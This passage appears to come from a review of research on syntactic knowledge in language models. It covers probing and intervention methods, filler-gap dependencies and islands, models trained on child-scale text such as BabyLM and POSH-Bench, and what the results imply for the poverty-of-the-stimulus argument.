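Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* whether models whose syntax is easier to recover with probes also perform better on syntactic tests. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, then compared the probes' accuracy in recovering dependency trees with the models' accuracy on BLiMP.

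Probe scores had no clear relationship with BLiMP accuracy. A structural-probe score 10 percentage points higher went with BLiMP accuracy only 1.3 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). For filler-gap sentences, the estimated difference was −0.3 points and indistinguishable from zero. Two of the three probes significantly predicted accuracy on agreement between pronouns and their antecedents, as in "Mary saw herself". But a control probe, trained only to recover similarities between word meanings, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms. A correlation with one category may therefore have no syntactic explanation.

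The researchers also examined individual sentences from two difficult agreement sets and two difficult filler-gap sets, checking whether the structural probe recovered the link that mattered for the choice, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, whether the probe recovered the link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time.

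These results show that a high probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's behaviour. The models may still use syntactic structure, since most of them had fairly similar BLiMP scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and a model could use structure in a form that a dependency probe can't recover.

Probes can still show what information a model contains. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used the difference between the average vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a probe. It separated the two groups in 25 models and generalised across many grammatical phenomena. But a model could contain this distinction without using it to predict a word after "liked".

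### Evidence of presence and evidence of use

The methods differ mainly in whether they change the model's activity and how much of it they change.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain information about a property. | The model may not use it. |
| Activation patching | A component's output affects the prediction. | The output may contain several kinds of information. |
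| Distributed alignment search | Changing one direction affects the prediction. | The direction may depend on the words used in training. |
| Altering a probe's directions | The model's predictions depend on information close to what the probe detects. | The change may also affect related information. |
| Amplifying heads | Stronger output from the heads changes behaviour. | Other heads might produce the same change. |

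Negative results from interventions also need caution. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that their method changes only linear directions, while a neural network's layers are nonlinear. So even if an intervention in layer 3 has no effect, the model may still use clause boundaries there in a form that the eight directions do not capture.

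## Can a model learn gaps from as much language as a child hears?

The Pythia models whose attention heads carry a filler's information to the verb were trained on far more text than any person encounters. Their success shows that a network with no built-in grammar can learn the dependency from text, but not that it could do so from the speech a young child hears. An old argument in linguistics depends on whether that speech is enough.

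### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The "stimulus" is the language that reaches a learner. According to the argument, it contains too little evidence to explain the grammar that every child acquires. In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy set out a version that amounts to this:

1. Children learn their language either by general-purpose methods or with the help of strong biases specific to language.
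2. What children hear is consistent with infinitely many sets of rules.
3. Children nevertheless reliably arrive at the rules of their own language.
4. No general-purpose method would favor those rules over the others.
5. Therefore, children have strong biases specific to language.

Language models bear on premise 4. LSTMs and transformers have no obvious preference for linguistic structure, and researchers also use them to model proteins and handwriting. If such a network learns how gaps work, a general-purpose method can find the right rules.

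The amount of training text matters because premise 4 is about what can be learned from a child's input. A model trained on web-scale text refutes the claim that no amount of text is enough, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the amount a child hears is not enough. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy assume that a child hears about 30,000 words a day, or 11 million a year, and use this rate to work out how long a child would take to hear as much language as each of their four models was trained on.

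| Model | Training text | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia LSTM | 90 million tokens | an 8-year-old |
| Google LSTM | 1 billion tokens | an 80-year-old |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion tokens | 10 lifetimes |
| GPT-3 | about 114 billion words | 100 lifetimes |

A failure after training on as much language as a child hears is also ambiguous, because the network may be bad at using the evidence in the text. Lan and colleagues therefore retrained an LSTM on extra examples to check that it could learn the patterns it had missed.

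### What children know and how much they have heard

Children become sensitive to the link between fillers and gaps at about 18 months, according to experiments that Desai and Nair cite, including one by Laurel Perkins and Jeffrey Lidz (2021). The paper *Mind the Gap* reports that in their second year children begin to learn which verbs require objects, and that they acquire movement dependencies only after that. GPT-2 also learned transitivity before gaps.

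Knowledge of where gaps are forbidden comes later. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* collects these results from earlier experiments, in which children produced sentences or showed how they understood them:

| Knowledge tested | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| No gap inside an adjunct clause | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| No gap inside a complex noun phrase | 55.3% (ages 3–4) | 92.5% (ages 4–5) |
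| Forming questions by the hierarchical rule | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |

Estimates of how many words children have heard by age five vary widely. The same paper cites ranges of 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. If children hear words at a steady rate, the widest range implies about 2 to 18 million words by 18 months.

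Few of the words a child hears are in relative clauses. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition*, wrote a program that finds questions and relative clauses, and ran it on 2.8 million utterances by children and the people talking to them. Main-clause questions were roughly ten times as frequent as relative clauses. In a smaller set of 56,461 utterances addressed to children, the program found 4,950 main-clause questions with an object gap, such as "Who did the professor praise?", but only 121 object relatives, not counting those without a word such as "who" or "that".

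A child who connected questions with relative clauses could use the many questions they hear to learn about the rarer relative clauses. To see whether models do this, Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers on about 2 million tokens of speech to children. They removed main-clause questions from the text for one group of 15 models, embedded questions for another, and relative clauses for a third. Each removal hurt performance on the missing construction more than on the other two, which the researchers take as a sign that models learn constructions piecemeal. But direct examples also teach a model the typical words and word order of a construction, so even a learner with one general rule for gaps would do somewhat worse on that construction without them.

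### Models trained on 10 and 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child or adolescent encounters. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), a different paper from the one on children, Chang, Huang and colleagues used the challenge's texts to train two copies of GPT-2 small, one on 10 million words and one on 100 million. Roughly 70% of the text was speech to children or other child-oriented language. They also included two successful entries from the 2024 competition: ConcreteGPT, trained on 10 million words ordered from concrete to abstract, and BabbleGPT, trained on 100 million words converted into speech sounds. As a benchmark, they used the original GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

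The researchers used the four-sentence design with embedded questions. They had 20 sets of sentences for each of five tests: object gaps and prepositional gaps at various distances from the filler, double gaps, and two types of island. The island sentences looked like these, slightly shortened:

- \*You mentioned what your coworker stated whether the intern sent __ to the client.
- \*We found out what the parade started after the mayor gave __ in front of the crowd.

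The table shows the results over the whole embedded clause. "Island learned" means that the licensing interaction was smaller inside the island.

| Model | Training text | "Whether" question | Adjunct clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 million words | dependency not learned | dependency not learned |
| ConcreteGPT | 10 million words | gap expected, island ignored | dependency not learned |
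| GPT-2 small | 100 million words | island learned | gap expected, island ignored |
| BabbleGPT | 100 million words | gap expected, island ignored | gap expected, island ignored |
| Original GPT-2 | 40 gigabytes | island learned | island learned |

The GPT-2 trained on 10 million words showed no significant licensing interaction in any test, even for permitted gaps. The version trained on 100 million words learned object gaps, and extra words between filler and gap did not significantly weaken the effect. Neither the 100-million-word version nor BabbleGPT learned prepositional gaps, the kind in "the person that they sold the land to __".

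With only 20 sets of sentences per test, these experiments could easily miss a small effect. The smaller models also did better on other measures. For example, a filler raised the 10-million-word GPT-2's surprisal at a filled object, which is half of the expected pattern. Longer training did not consistently help. After 15 passes through the text, the 100-million-word model had lost its earlier success on object gaps and "whether" questions, and after 20 it had regained only part of it.

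Chang and colleagues also retrained both models after adding 100 sentences with adjunct clauses but no gaps. The larger model improved on one measure, but neither fully learned the island. The researchers conclude that the models lack the inborn biases that help people learn. This experiment weakly supports that conclusion. The larger corpus already contained 20,115 sentences with adjunct clauses, so the addition increased their number by only 0.5%. An adjunct clause without a gap is also little evidence of whether a gap would be allowed there.

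### POSH-Bench

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang and colleagues introduce POSH-Bench, a set of minimal pairs for phenomena that linguists often use in this argument. They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. Speech made up about three quarters of the three smaller training sets, but only 38% of the largest. They trained each type of neural network three times on each set, using different random seeds.

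POSH-Bench has 500 pairs for each of nine tests. The six below involve questions or islands, and four of those six contain relative clauses.

| Test | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a subject relative | Will the man who did read the book leave? | \*Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Question with an object relative | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | \*Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
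| The same without "who" | Can the man the boy did see explain? | \*Did the man the boy see can explain? |
| Relative-clause island | What did Ruth who helped the girl like __? | \*What did Ruth who helped __ like the girl? |
| Adjunct island | Who did he trust __ after seeing Jack? | \*Who did he trust Jack after seeing __? |
| Wh-island | What did the girl see that he likes __? | \*What did the girl see whether he likes __? |

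A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a lower perplexity. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the researchers instead asked the model which of the two sentences was grammatical. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Transformer, 10M words | Transformer, 100M | LSTM, 100M | 5-gram, 100M | GPT-2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a subject relative | 61.5 | 57.7 | 50.3 | 47.2 | 79.6 | 99.8 |
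| Question with an object relative | 54.0 | 47.9 | 41.5 | 62.2 | 81.0 | 99.8 |
| The same without "who" | 51.5 | 50.0 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| Relative-clause island | 37.4 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 36.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Adjunct island | 73.5 | 94.3 | 94.6 | 80.4 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Wh-island | 93.7 | 84.9 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 93.6 |

On questions with object relatives, the transformers still performed at chance after training on 100 million words. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine tests, and even GPT-2 did far better than the child-scale models, so models can learn the pairs with enough text.

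However, the low scores do not show that child-scale models fail to predict gaps in object relatives, because both sentences in a pair have the same gap after "see". To choose correctly, a model has to identify where the relative clause ends and which auxiliary verb belongs to the main clause. The scores may also be lower because the acceptable sentences are slightly odd. People seldom use an emphatic "did" in a relative clause, as in "who the boy did see".

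The 5-gram model is a useful check on the high scores. It was right on 75% of the wh-island pairs at 100 million words and on 100% in one of the 50-million-word conditions, although the filler was often outside its window. The sentences in each pair differ by only one word, so a model that assigns a higher probability to "see that" than to "see whether" can pass without having learned anything about gaps. The 5-gram model also scored higher than both neural networks on questions with object relatives, perhaps because "the boy see will" is an unlikely sequence. For question formation, the transformers averaged 55.7% at 10 million words, while the 5-gram model scored 60.7%. The transformers' average is therefore not evidence that they learned hierarchical patterns, although Yang and colleagues interpret their above-chance averages at 10 million words that way.

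The relative-clause island is more informative because the 5-gram model scored well below chance. The transformers rose from 37.4% to 65.4%, which suggests they learned something about where a gap can go. Children aged four to five were right 92.5% of the time in the experiment on complex noun phrases, but the researchers warn that the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Removing the direct evidence

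Yang and colleagues also tested whether the rare sentences that directly support the right rule make a difference. They filtered copies of the 10-, 30- and 50-million-word texts to remove questions whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" They also removed sentences that directly show which noun a word like "herself" can refer to. The 10-million-word scores in the table above come from this filtered text.

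Removing the direct evidence hardly affected question formation. At 50 million words, the transformers scored 53.8% without it and 54.1% with it. But these models had not learned the rule even from the full text, so the experiment cannot show whether direct evidence would matter to a model that learned the rule better.

The filter may have affected relative-clause islands instead. It removed questions with a relative clause in the subject, and "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is such a question. At 30 million words, the transformers scored 43.7% on these islands with the filtered text and 60.5% with the full text. The difference was smaller at 10 and 50 million words, results varied between training runs, and the LSTMs showed no such loss.

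The type of text also affected scores. Transformers trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia scored 62.1% on questions with object relatives, compared with 47.9% for those trained on the child-oriented text. Wikipedia sentences averaged about 23 words and the child-oriented ones fewer than nine, so Wikipedia probably contained more complex subjects. A model trained on Wikipedia may therefore have had an advantage over a child who heard the same number of words.

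### Which built-in biases helped?

If children succeed because they start with certain biases, giving a model similar biases should help it too. Yang and colleagues tried three with a small transformer and 10 million words:

- **Nesting:** before it saw any English, the model trained on an artificial language of matching opening and closing brackets.
- **Tree structure:** during training, the model learned to direct its attention according to the distances between words in each sentence's parse tree.
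- **Recency:** the model initially favored nearby words, and this preference faded as training continued, to imitate a child's growing memory.

The recency bias subtracts a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word:

penalty = rᵗ × d

Here d is the word's distance in tokens, t is the number of passes through the text, and r is 0.6. When t is 1, a word five tokens back has a penalty of 3, which cuts its weight relative to the current word by a factor of about 20. When t is 10, the same word's penalty is 0.03, which barely changes its weight.

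Tree structure gave the best results on three broad grammar benchmarks, including BLiMP. On POSH-Bench, it helped with question formation and with words like "herself", but not with islands. Combining nesting and recency helped with islands. None of the biases improved everything, and the benefits on POSH-Bench were smaller and less consistent than on the broad benchmarks.

The tree-structure result is also hard to relate to children. That model received a parse of every training sentence, which gave it information about English as well as a bias toward hierarchical structure. A child would first have to work out the parse of each sentence.

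### A shared representation during training

Surprisal tests may miss a representation that is only beginning to form. Desai and Nair therefore examined the internal activations of a GPT-2 small model trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM text. At 19 checkpoints, they used distributed alignment search to find directions that control whether the model treats a filler as present. They tested main-clause questions, which children hear often, and topicalization, which children hardly ever hear. They did not test relative clauses.

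The directions had almost no effect after 1 million words, with a log-odds score of about 0.8. The score was about 3 at 10 million words, so the intervention changed the odds between the two possible next words by a factor of about 20. Scores above 8, a factor of about 3,000, appeared only after roughly 50 million words.

At 100 million words, directions also worked across constructions, though less well:

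| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Desai and Nair expected more transfer from the frequent construction to the rare one, but found the reverse. They suggest the model may have developed a representation specific to questions because its training data contained so many of them. With further training, transfer became about equally strong in both directions.

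They conclude that the model learns a partly shared representation but needs far more language than a child does. The effect was still weak after ten million words of training, which is within the range that children may have heard by 18 months. The comparison is rough because a log-odds score and a toddler's response measure different things, and no score corresponds to what an 18-month-old knows. Arora and colleagues also showed that the method can find directions that change arbitrary predictions, so some of the increase may not be specific to gaps.

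### Do these results count for or against innate syntax?

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy think their models' success refutes the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument as it applies to the structures they tested. Across tests of seven types of island, a filler's effect inside the island was indistinguishable from zero in 42 of 64 measurements and significantly smaller than in a permitted position in 28 of 32 comparisons. The Wikipedia LSTM did about as well as GPT-3, which was trained on over a thousand times more text.

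They also tested whether islands simply make a model lose information about earlier words. If a model keeps that information, "the actress" should make "her" more likely than "his" later in the sentence, even inside an island. In their tests of "whether" questions and coordinated phrases, this gender effect persisted inside the island while the filler's effect shrank, so the models had not lost all earlier information.

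Other researchers go further and use the models' successes to question whether learners need any language-specific representations. Desai and Nair cite Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) among them.

The Wikipedia LSTM's success is the strongest evidence on this side, because its training text is closest in size to a child's input. But its 90 million tokens are still more than any of the estimates of what children hear by age five, when they already know several island constraints, and the text was written for adults. The results of Chang and colleagues and of POSH-Bench suggest that these differences matter.

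Lan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, because the same four models handled parasitic gaps and across-the-board extraction unreliably, even with up to 100 lifetimes of text. They attribute this to the text, because their LSTM improved when retrained. But they acknowledge that the network may be unable to learn such patterns fully, which would make it unsuitable for assessing the argument.

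The LSTM that Howitt and colleagues retrained did not transfer what it learned from one construction to another. If children do transfer such knowledge, something must lead them to connect constructions that differ on the surface. Desai and Nair propose that children combine general statistical learning with biases specific to language.

The models' inefficiency is good evidence that children have some advantage, but not that the advantage is specific to language. Children hear intonation, interact with other people and usually know what a speaker is talking about, while these models receive only text. Yang and colleagues note that blind children also acquire language, so vision cannot be essential. A better general-purpose learner might also need less text. Yang and colleagues argue that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these generalisations, but that learning as efficiently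 as a child requires biases beyond those they tried.

Similar islands appear in many unrelated languages, which is one argument for innate syntax. Even if a model learned every English island from 10 million words, its success would not explain this similarity. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy expect the strongest evidence on either side to come from comparisons between languages.
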